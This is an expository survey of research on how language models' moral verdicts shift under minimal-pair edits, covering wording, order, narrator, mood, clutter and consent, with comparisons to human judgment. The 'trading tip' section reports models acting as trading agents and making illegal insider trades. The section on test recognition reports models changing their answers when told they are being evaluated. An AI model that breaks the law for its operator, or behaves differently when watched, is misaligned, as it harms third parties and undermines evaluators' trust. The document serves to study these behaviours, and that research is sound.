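For the reversed order, the standard error with 100 runs of each version is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100), or about 0.07. The gap of 0.11 is 1.6 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten, so the researcher can conclude only that order may affect this model's verdict. With 400 runs of each version, the standard error halves. If the percentages stay the same, the gap is then 3.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 500 attempts, so the researcher can conclude that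 order does affect the verdict.

The last column shows how little we can learn from a single run of each version, since even consent raises the rate of disagreement only from 47% to 60%.

Reversing the considerations doesn't count as a flip, because "wrong" remains the more probable verdict at 51%. But a researcher with 100 runs would find "wrong" in the minority about 38% of the time, and would then record a flip even though the model's actual probabilities still favor "wrong". The paired shift is less sensitive to which side of 50% the sample falls on, because it is about 11 points in either case, within sampling error.

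Consent has about five times the effect of order, and it should have the larger effect. But the model still fails the invariance condition, and more runs will make the failure clearer. A researcher who tries many irrelevant edits should also expect some false alarms. Among 20 edits with no effect, about one will exceed two standard errors by chance, so a surprising result needs a new set of runs before anyone relies on it.

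### Moral judgment and other kinds of judgment inside a model

Minimal pairs can also help locate the parts of a model that produce a verdict. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used them to investigate whether models have components specifically for moral judgment. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for an evaluation of conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component that changes the model's answer could be responding to any of the three.

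To separate them, the researchers compared moral pairs with pairs about other standards, and showed every pair with and without the word "morally". They tested 14 models, the original and instruction-trained versions of seven: Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion, and Gemma 2B. These are small models from 2024, and they completed short phrases instead of answering in a chat.

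| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (the agent's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
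| Descriptive (no conduct judged) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The two versions of a pair differed in one to three tokens and had equal token counts. Five annotators, who knew neither the categories nor the hypothesis, rated 242 candidate pairs. They chose the better version, said whether the pair involved judging anyone's conduct, and scored from 0 to 3 how far each of the five standards applied. The researchers kept a pair if at least four annotators chose the intended version as better, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and its moral score met a further limit. This left 227 pairs. The moral pairs averaged 2.8 on the moral scale, and the other pairs averaged 0.2. In most of the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

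The researchers scored an answer by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving words. The difference between the two versions' scores measured how much more approving the model's answer was for the better version.

They then examined attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on the worse version of a pair, but replaced the output of one head with the output that head had produced on the better version. If the score changed, the head carried some of the difference between the versions. Equal token counts meant that every position in one version had a counterpart in the other. If *e*ᵢₕ is the effect of head *h* on pair *i*, the head's share is:

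shareᵢₕ = |*e*ᵢₕ| / Σ|*e*ᵢₖ|, with the sum over all heads *k*

An earlier search had found ten heads in each model that affected answers about moral pairs much more than answers about things like the weather. On the new pairs, these heads affected answers for every standard. Their share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs when the prompt contained "morally", with a 97.5% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. When the prompt contained "morally", removing the heads' output reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. Without the word, the median reductions were 18% and 21%.

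The result also held on text the researchers had not written. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an older collection of moral test cases, removing the ten heads eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. But when the models chose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. The finding therefore applies mainly to verdicts that a model expresses in words such as "good" and "wrong".

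The earlier search shows how a mismatched control can mislead. In Llama-3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on the original controls, which described things and mostly ended in phrases such as "is typically". Averaged over all heads, the effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on controls. When Liga and colleagues substituted controls about prudence, etiquette and other non-moral standards that ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. Most of the extra effect that had seemed specific to morality came from differences in the form or general subject of the controls.

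The descriptive pairs had a similar problem, because they were the only ones about things rather than people. The ten heads had about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, which suggested that the heads responded to judged conduct. To test this, the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the difference between these pairs and the normative ones disappeared.

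### Cue words

The word "morally" had a clearer effect on the features learned by sparse autoencoders, separate programs that approximate a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues found the features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, but these responded mainly to the word at the end of the prompt. In one set of features from Llama-3.2 1B, average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts ending in "morally" and fell to 0.007 when the ending became "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the ending became "morally".

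The new pairs confirmed this. With "morally" at the end, phrases about harvests and other nonmoral topics activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. "Ethically" produced about four fifths of the response to "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results are weaker evidence about the models than the results on attention heads. They are still a good reason not to label a feature "moral" just because it responds to moral questions.

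The cue word "morally" also changed the answers. With it, the median gap between the better and worse versions was 1.00 for moral pairs, 0.69 for other normative pairs and 0.37 for descriptive ones. Without it, the gaps were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. Adding the word made the models look about 40% more sensitive to moral differences. Researchers should keep the question identical within a pair and be careful when comparing the sensitivity of models that answered differently worded questions.

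Even so, two results suggest that the models distinguish morality from manners. On 81 to 92% of the prompts, they gave the annotators' chosen standard the highest probability as a completion of "is a matter of", compared with 20% expected by chance. In seven of the eight smallest models, removing the internal information associated with moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11% and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

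The researchers also wrote "twins", which are two minimal pairs with the same scenario and edit but a different potential victim. For example, in one pair a driver sets off with or without fastening a child's seatbelt, and in its twin the seatbelt is the driver's own. The models distinguished the better version from the worse more strongly when the risk fell on others than when it fell on the person acting in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less strongly in none.

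A model could therefore respond correctly to consent through components that it also uses to judge table manners. Finding those components would show how the verdict changes, but not that the model treats consent as a moral reason. Larger models may be organised differently.

### Edits that change two things

The raffle pairs corrected a control that had varied two things at once. Editing a single case can also change two things, and the second often isn't stated in the text. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling a country "a democracy" also affects what respondents believe about where it is. Researchers can attribute a difference in answers to democracy itself only if the descriptions they compare leave beliefs about everything else the same.

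Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found this problem in language models. In their example, as summarised in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), changing a product's price from $5 to $8 led the model to infer that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too.

*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that this makes the cause ill-defined, because nobody can specify everything else that a one-word edit changes in how the model interprets the prompt. The measured effect of consent is then partly the effect of how the prompt expresses it. The practical answer is to express the feature in several ways. The flatmate could ask by phone, leave a note or have a standing arrangement with Sam. If all three lower the probability of "wrong" by similar amounts, the drop is unlikely to be a side effect of mentioning a phone call. A control edit also helps,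 such as one in which she phones that morning to talk about her holiday.

Researchers can also keep the background constant by spelling it out, but this can distort the model's response. Gui and Toubia found that details stated in a prompt carried too much weight compared with realistic human behaviour, a distortion they call focalism. If the letter case states that the flatmate is not expecting anything urgent, the model may treat urgency as the point of the question.

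A model may also respond to permission partly because a short story that mentions permission seems to be about it. The pair with "collect" and "open" reduces this risk because both versions mention a request. The researcher could add a third version in which the flatmate asks Sam to leave her post alone. If permission and prohibition shift the verdict in opposite directions from a version that mentions neither, the mention alone cannot explain both shifts.

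### Familiar scenarios and edits written by models

A model's training data may include a published scenario and the usual verdict on it. If the model applies that verdict to the edited version, it will seem less sensitive to morally relevant changes, and more invariant to irrelevant ones, than it is on unfamiliar cases.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) edited 30 moral scenarios from published studies so that a small change in wording greatly changed the meaning. In one, they changed the reason a person cuts off an elder's beard from "to shame him" to "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, the average human rating of this act rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.9 to −3.82.

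| Rater | Average change in rating over the 30 scenarios |
|---|---|
| People | 2.20 |
| Centaur (Llama-3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments) | 1.25 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 |

Schröder and colleagues suggest that the models generalised from similar wording in their training data instead of from meaning. Alternatively, a model may have treated "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions said that odd wordings were not errors. That would not explain why GPT-4o-mini rated a campaign to free "rightfully convicted prisoners" at 3.81, almost the same as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners. The experiment cannot show whether familiarity was the cause, because a model that overlooks small changes in wording would make the same mistake on a new scenario. Testing this would require similar edits to newly written scenarios.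 All four models are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

Sauter and Schirmer considered the same risk. The training data for 21 of their 22 models extended past the publication of the original dilemmas. They judged contamination unlikely because they found no widespread discussion of the dilemmas online. New cases give better protection. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* used posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce overlap with training data.

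Writing new pairs by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model write the edits. The two versions may then differ in style as well as in the intended feature, particularly if a person wrote the original. One precaution is to have the same model rewrite the original without changing any facts, and to use that version as the base case. A model may also respond differently to text it wrote itself, so *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* excluded Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the edits, from judging them. Two people checked 100 edited disputes and found that all of them preserved the central conflict and 94% passed every check. The failures were small faults, such as a change of tone, but a 6% rate is still not negligible when the surface edits flipped only 7.5% of verdicts.

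Language models are also lenient when they check minimal pairs. A Claude model drafted the pairs for Liga and colleagues, and three other models later answered the same questions as the human annotators. Their combined answers would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators' ratings had ruled out, while groups of three human annotators would have kept between 3 and 14.

### Models that recognise a test

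A short dilemma followed by two labelled options looks like a test, and a model may answer it differently from a similar question in ordinary use. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the experiment with a notice at the start of the prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The notice reduced the bias in almost all the models that received it. Without the notice, most models showed little or no clear sign of recognising a test, although the summaries of reasoning that some companies provide may omit such signs.

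Minimal pairs partly protect against distortion from a model recognising that it is being tested. If recognition makes the model 10 points more likely to answer "wrong" on both versions, the paired shift stays the same. But recognition could also make the model less sensitive to irrelevant details than it is in ordinary use. An edit can also make only one version look like a test, as when a stranger in an everyday story becomes one of five people tied to a railway track. A researcher can run each pair with and without telling the model that it is being evaluated, then compare the paired shifts. Putting the case inside a realistic request, such as a message from Sam asking whether he owes his flatmate an apology, makes the test harder to recognise.

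## Wording, order, mood and irrelevant detail

Researchers have tested most of the features that people would call irrelevant in the letter case, some with minimal pairs and some with looser comparisons. How far a verdict moves depends on the edit, the model, how evenly balanced the case was before the edit, and whether the researchers asked for a verdict or for something else.

### Labels and layout

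Few people would say that an option's label should affect who lives or dies. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how labels affect models' answers to dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that asked the public whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each dilemma offers two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", in which different groups die. The groups can differ in number, species, age, social status, fitness and gender.

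They first repeated a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, which had found that several models shared human preferences such as sparing people over pets. Using 50,000 dilemmas and Llama 2 7B, they got almost the same results as Takemoto. Then they renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 now chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks (B) should show no preferences, but it appeared to have some because Takemoto's program for generating dilemmas had not balanced the two options. Choosing Case 1 saved the larger group in 6,256 dilemmas and the smaller group in 2,086. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have saved the larger group in 75% of these dilemmas and appeared to prefer saving more people.

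Oh and Demberg corrected the program and tested more models. The table shows how often four of them chose a different outcome after an edit to the prompt.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53.2% | 38.3% | 36.4% | 19.8% |
| Labels swap places, descriptions stay | 65.0% | 10.0% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| Descriptions swap places, labels stay | 51.7% | 78.2% | 43.1% | 19.3% |
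| Double bars separate the parts of the prompt | 25.4% | 11.5% | 28.2% | 10.9% |
| The instruction becomes a question | 69.0% | 8.8% | 30.2% | 11.3% |
| Same choice under all 16 prompts | 0% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 12.6% |

The comparison includes no repeat of the original prompt, so chance accounts for part of every figure. The rate of change with the double bars is a rough upper limit on that part. For Llama 3.1 70B that rate was 10.9%, so chance cannot explain most of the 36.7% of choices that changed when the labels swapped places.

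Swapping the labels changed only 10% of Mistral's choices, while swapping the descriptions changed 78%. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label, but a model that favoured "Case 1" would change its choice under both swaps. A preference for whichever outcome is in a certain position fits the figures better.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also reports results for dilemmas in which the groups differed in only one respect, with about 1,000 dilemmas for each difference. Here a flip means that the model's three answers (to the original prompt, to an edited prompt and to the same edited prompt with lettered options) did not all agree. Choosing at random between the two options would produce a flip 75% of the time. Averaged over the edits, Llama 3.1 70B flipped on 16% of choices between people and pets, 22% between more and fewer lives, 59% between young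 and old, and 70% between men and women.

The figure for men and women is close to random, which may not be a fault, because a model with no preference for either group has to pick arbitrarily when the prompt demands a one-word answer. The flips on numbers and species are harder to justify, but they came disproportionately from the edit that listed "Case 2" before "Case 1". That edit flipped 73% of the choices about numbers and 54% of those about species, while most other edits flipped fewer than 20%. The model may sometimes have favoured the same outcome but written the wrong case number.

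The models could at least follow the instructions. When one outcome killed the pedestrians and the other killed nobody, they chose correctly at high rates across prompts.

### A trading tip

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tested a model's own decision rather than its judgement of someone else. The model plays a trading agent at a struggling company, and a colleague gives it an illegal tip about a coming merger. The researchers wrote 36 versions of this published scenario with different names, punctuation or wording. They ran each version 300 times on seven models and counted how often the model traded on the tip.

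GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the illegal trade in every run. DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often made it, and for three of these four the rate was 0% in some versions and between 70% and 88% in others. Llama 3.3 made the trade in 88% of runs when its employer was called Phoenix Asset Management and in 43% when it was called Meridian Partners. With 300 runs for each name, that gap is about 13 standard errors.

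The name changes alter only the names, but the full rewrites can change more than the wording. In one, a stock that "will skyrocket" became one that "should jump significantly". This implies a smaller benefit to the company, which could affect the decision.

The three models that always refused pass the invariance condition, but a model that refused every trade, legal or not, would also pass. Henselmans and Prinzhorn acknowledge that the refusals don't establish general robustness.

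A follow-up from the same foundation, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, used 200 further rewordings of different lengths, with 100 runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4 again refused every time. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and in about 1% on shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in about 30% of runs on slightly shorter versions and 0% on much shorter ones. The follow-up leaves the cause open but suggests that the scenario may have entered the models' training data along with accounts of models misbehaving in it, and that newer models may imitate those accounts. Another possibility is that a much shorter version conveys less of the pressure on the agent, in which case the edit changed something morally relevant.

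### Who tells the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva applied eleven edits to 2,939 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?". The small surface edits had little effect beyond noise, but changing who tells the story flipped many more verdicts.

One rewrite kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" This flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Another told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which flipped 27.3%. In 37.9% of the disputes, verdicts held under the surface edits but flipped under a change of narrator. Flipped verdicts usually went from blaming one side to blaming both or neither.

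| Model | New narrator | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt | No instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.2% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the narrator and also adapted the evaluation prompt to each format, so some of the flips may come from the question rather than the story. One could also dispute that the narrator's voice is irrelevant, because a first-person account may suggest things about the person giving it.

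Six other edits added or changed a sentence about how the narrator or other people saw the dispute, and flipped 10.8% of verdicts on average. When the narrator reported that others disapproved, verdicts against the narrator rose by 4.3 percentage points. The models also tended to blame narrators more when they defended themselves. In one dispute, a man had tried to steer his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but switched to blaming him when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Some of these sentences carry a little evidence, so a change of verdict after one of them isn't clearly a failure of invariance.

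### How the researcher asks

The last three columns of the table show changes to how the task was set up, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call the protocol. In their standard prompt, they asked the model for a verdict and then an explanation. In the first alternative, they asked for the explanation before the verdict. In the second, they moved the original instructions into the system prompt, a separate field where developers put standing instructions. In the third, they gave the model only the dispute, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free-form reply into one of five verdicts.

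None of these changes alters the facts of the dispute, yet the protocols that asked for a set format agreed only 67.6% of the time. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. The two models' percentages each come from 100 disputes and have standard errors of three to five points, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, protocol looks more powerful next to the 7.5% for surface edits than it would if both were tested on the same disputes. For the protocol experiment, the researchers drew equal numbers of disputes from four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those are the most stable kind. The protocol sample therefore contains a larger share of disputes whose verdicts flip easily.

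Without instructions, the models gave no verdict in 21% of replies, compared with 2% or less under the other two alternatives, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The sorting of replies into verdicts is uncertain, since two people who checked 100 replies agreed on the exact verdict in only 66% of cases, although they agreed on whether the narrator was to blame in 89%. Even so, across all the protocol changes, 1,715 verdicts moved towards clearing the narrator and 395 towards blaming them. Someone who describes a quarrel to a chatbot usually supplies no list of verdicts, so the condition without instructions is the closest to ordinary use. A study that requires a label may therefore greatly overstate how often a model blames the narrator in ordinary use.

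### Why close cases flip most

Some verdicts flip much more often than others. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, edits to the disputes overturned 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, 51% of verdicts that everybody was, 30% of verdicts against the narrator and 9% of verdicts against the other party. Together these rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the overall rate was 12.4%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Similarly, in the DeepMind experiment on consistency training, swapping the options flipped far more verdicts on ambiguous scenarios than on clear ones.

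Irrelevant edits flip close verdicts more easily partly because of how scores convert to probabilities. When a model chooses between two answers at temperature 1, the probability of "wrong" is 1/(1 + e^−*g*), where *g* is the score for "wrong" minus the score for "permissible". Suppose an irrelevant edit lowers *g* by 0.5 in every case. A probability of 0.55 then falls to 0.43, which changes the more likely verdict to "permissible", while a probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.92. The flip rate counts only the first case, even though *g* changed by the same amount in both.

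Verdicts on close cases also change between runs of the same unedited text. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 disputes 15 times each and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. Verdicts flipped more often after edits in disputes with higher entropy, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The fitted flip rate was 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

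Noise alone could account for most of the second range. At an entropy of 0.4, for example, a model gives one verdict in 65% of runs and another in 35%, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree 46% of the time. At an entropy of 0.05, they would disagree about 3% of the time. The edits therefore seem to have added most to the flip rate in disputes where the model had been nearly certain, even though flips were more common in the others. Researchers who want to know where irrelevant features have real influence should subtract the noise floor separately for close and clear cases.

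### Mood

An upsetting or pleasant experience earlier in the day should not affect whether an unrelated act is wrong. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such distractors change models' moral judgments. They used 30 short stories and 30 photographs, each set split evenly among positive, neutral and negative items. In one positive story, "you" enjoy coffee and a newspaper on a Saturday morning. In one negative story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. The team left out anything extreme, such as a death in the family, because it might excuse someone from an ordinary duty.

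The researchers put the stories before three kinds of moral question. The first kind came from MoralChoice, where the model chose which of two actions it would take in 687 clear and 680 ambiguous scenarios. The second asked the model to call 500 everyday situations from Norm Bank good, acceptable or wrong. The third used 250 posts from "Am I the Asshole?". The models were Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1, the only large one. The researchers read the answer probabilities directly, which avoids most of the sampling noise in the other studies.

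| Measure | Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the rule-following action, clear scenarios | Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Answers "wrong", everyday situations | Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
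| | Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

In the clear scenarios, only Llama changed much. Its probability of choosing the rule-following action fell by 30 points after a negative story and by 21 after a neutral one about something like brushing one's hair. Most of the fall therefore came from having any story in the prompt, and the story's negative mood accounted for about nine points.

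Negative stories had a much larger effect on the everyday situations. Even GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 55% to 87%. Gemma's reached 99.7%, although it had called more than a quarter of the situations good without a story. With a story, it barely distinguished good acts from bad ones, so the stories reduced its sensitivity as well as its invariance.

The way the experiment presented the stories may explain some of this. For the everyday situations, the story was in the system prompt, addressed the model as "you", and was immediately followed by the instruction to judge. A model could reasonably treat that as a request to answer as someone who has just had the experience, and an accurate portrayal of an irritated person might well be harsher. One of Qwen3's written drafts is consistent with this. It discusses what someone who had lived with a messy roommate would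 be likely to do, and suggests that the user might be in a bad mood. Placing the story in an unrelated earlier message would better isolate the effect of mood.

On ambiguous scenarios, the stories shifted the probability of an action up or down by 10 to 21 points on average. After a neutral story, GPT-4.1's average shift was about 10 points, but its average probability for the first action rose only from 68.3% to 69.5% because the shifts in individual cases largely cancelled out. The stories also changed verdicts on the Reddit posts, but not in a consistent direction across models. Photographs had similar but weaker effects on MoralChoice.

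Shaw and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it increased the effect in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Turning on reasoning made little difference to Qwen3 4B in clear scenarios.

### Finding the relevant facts in clutter

Real cases come with details that nobody has sorted into relevant and irrelevant. Most test scenarios leave out such unsorted detail and use words such as "steal" that signal what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) studied how well models find the relevant features when the wording of a scenario doesn't signal them. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

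In the first experiment, six models and members of the public answered questions about 12 published scenarios. Raters, who were not asked for their own verdicts, then compared the answers in pairs and chose the one that better identified the relevant features. Four of the models did better than the public. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, no model did better than the public, and three did worse.

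The differences were moderate. On the researchers' scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.35 below the human answers, which means it would win about 41% of direct comparisons with them. Gemini 1.5 Flash would win about 45% and DeepSeek V3 about 47%. The human answers had an advantage, because the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each scenario but took the first response from each model. Answers from professional philosophers, selected in a similar way, did no better than those from the public.

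The irrelevant details may not have caused the decline, because the second set of scenarios was also new to the models, used plainer language and went to a different group of raters. The comparison did not use minimal pairs, which would have presented each scenario with and without those details.

In 2026, Kilov and colleagues made that comparison with MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. They added Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories to some versions, irrelevant details to others, and old chat histories on unrelated subjects to the rest. They tested eight much newer models at high reasoning effort: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B. Each model had to list the morally relevant features of a case.

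To compare two lists, the researchers used a program to turn each feature into a vector, so that features with similar meanings point in similar directions. They matched each feature with the most similar one on the other list and averaged the similarities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but their content stayed broadly the same.

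The score is an average, so one missing feature hardly affects it. Suppose nine of ten features match at 0.86 and the tenth, which decides the case, has disappeared, so that its closest match scores only 0.61. The average is still 0.835. The researchers did check that the measure can detect gross failures, and a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of clutter. Smaller failures could still go undetected. The main analysis also doesn't report a score for two sets of answers to the identical clean case, which would show how high a perfectly stable model could score.

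### Why the results conflict

MORPH-1K used the same emotional stories as Shaw and colleagues and reached a far more favourable result. The two studies used different tasks, and their models differed in size, age and reasoning.

Size probably explains some of the difference. Llama 3.1 70B was more stable than the 7B and 8B models in Oh and Demberg's tests, and Qwen2.5 0.5B scored poorly on MORPH-1K's own measure. But Shaw and colleagues found only a weak relation between size and stability, and some larger models were more easily distracted than smaller ones. Llama 3.3 70B also behaved differently depending on the name of its employer, and negative stories changed GPT-4.1's judgements by more than 30 points.

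There is less evidence that reasoning helps. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their protocol sample and found flip rates of 17.2% for o3-mini, 18.3% for Claude with extended thinking, 18.7% for DeepSeek R1 and 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The ordinary models had changed 22 to 28% of their verdicts between structured protocols. Protocols agreed less when a model rechecked its conclusion in its draft, probably because difficult disputes cause both the rechecking and the flips. But these reasoning models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the ones in MORPH-1K may use their reasoning better. Since Kilov and colleagues ran every model at high effort, their results can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

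The difference in task may matter most, because a model can list the same features in two versions of a case but weigh them differently. In the letter case, it might name the flatmate's privacy, the missing permission and the harmless contents both times, yet answer "wrong" after a story about a drunk man and "permissible" after one about a picnic. MORPH-1K would record perfect stability, while Shaw and colleagues' method would record a large shift. The cases also differed. Kilov and colleagues selected the clearest examples of each moral theme, and GPT-4.1 also changed little on clear scenarios.

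So the two findings are compatible. Newer models seem to recognise much the same considerations despite the noise, but it is uncertain whether their verdicts are equally steady. Asking the eight models for verdicts on the same cases, at low and high reasoning effort, would distinguish between the explanations. None of the experiments described here includes a model released since mid-2026, so current models may do better on either measure.

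### People

Order and wording also change people's moral judgments, which matters when interpreting a model's failures of invariance. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill reported in 1996 that students' answers to trolley dilemmas varied with the order of the dilemmas and with whether the options were worded as "saving" or "killing". Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that order influenced professional philosophers no less than other people. In a later experiment, they made some participants pause and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of order and wording, and philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue were just as susceptible.

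Demaree-Cotton estimates that a change of framing would alter about 20% of human judgments. A change of narrator flipped a similar share of the models' verdicts, and surface edits flipped far fewer. This comparison is rough because the human studies used different cases and edits.

In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), models from the GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 families and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to the same 22 dilemmas. When the two options conflicted morally, both groups preferred doing nothing to acting. This tendency, called omission bias, was stronger in the models.

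A second study, with nearly 500 people, distinguished a preference for inaction from a preference for answering "no". Sam could ask "Should I open the letter?" or "Should I leave it sealed?", and a consistent adviser who answers no to the first question should answer yes to the second. Cheung and colleagues found that the models, except GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" however the question was worded. Sam could therefore get opposite advice about the same act by rephrasing his question. The human participants did not have this bias. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the bias appeared across different models, ways of prompting and kinds of dilemma.

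Models may also overreact to how options are presented in decisions that are not about ethics. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents responded much more strongly than people to small changes in presentation.

The comparison between models and people is weaker for mood. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful around pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Those experiments measured helping, not moral verdicts, and critics have challenged their validity. Researchers would have to give people the same stories and 500 everyday situations that the models received to find out whether a bad smell sways a model more than a person.

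## Stakes, consent and intent

Sauter and Schirmer point out that researchers have studied how verdicts respond to morally relevant edits much less than to irrelevant ones. Most moral theories treat stakes, consent and intent as relevant, but in different ways. A small rise in the stakes may justify only a small change in the verdict, while a single word indicating consent can determine the verdict.

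### Stakes

The stakes of an act are the harms and benefits that might result from it. They depend on how large and likely each harm or benefit is, and how many people it would affect. In guidance reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Anthropic instructs its Claude models to weigh much the same factors, including the probability, severity and reversibility of harm and the number of people affected.

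The simplest way to combine these is to multiply them for each possible outcome *k* and add up the results:

Expected harm = Σ *p*ₖ × *n*ₖ × *h*ₖ

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome, *n* the number of people affected and *h* the harm to each. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, rely on some sum of this kind. Stakes usually matter in duty-based theories too, since most permit breaking a minor promise to save a life. Kant is a famous exception, because he held that one may not lie even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding.

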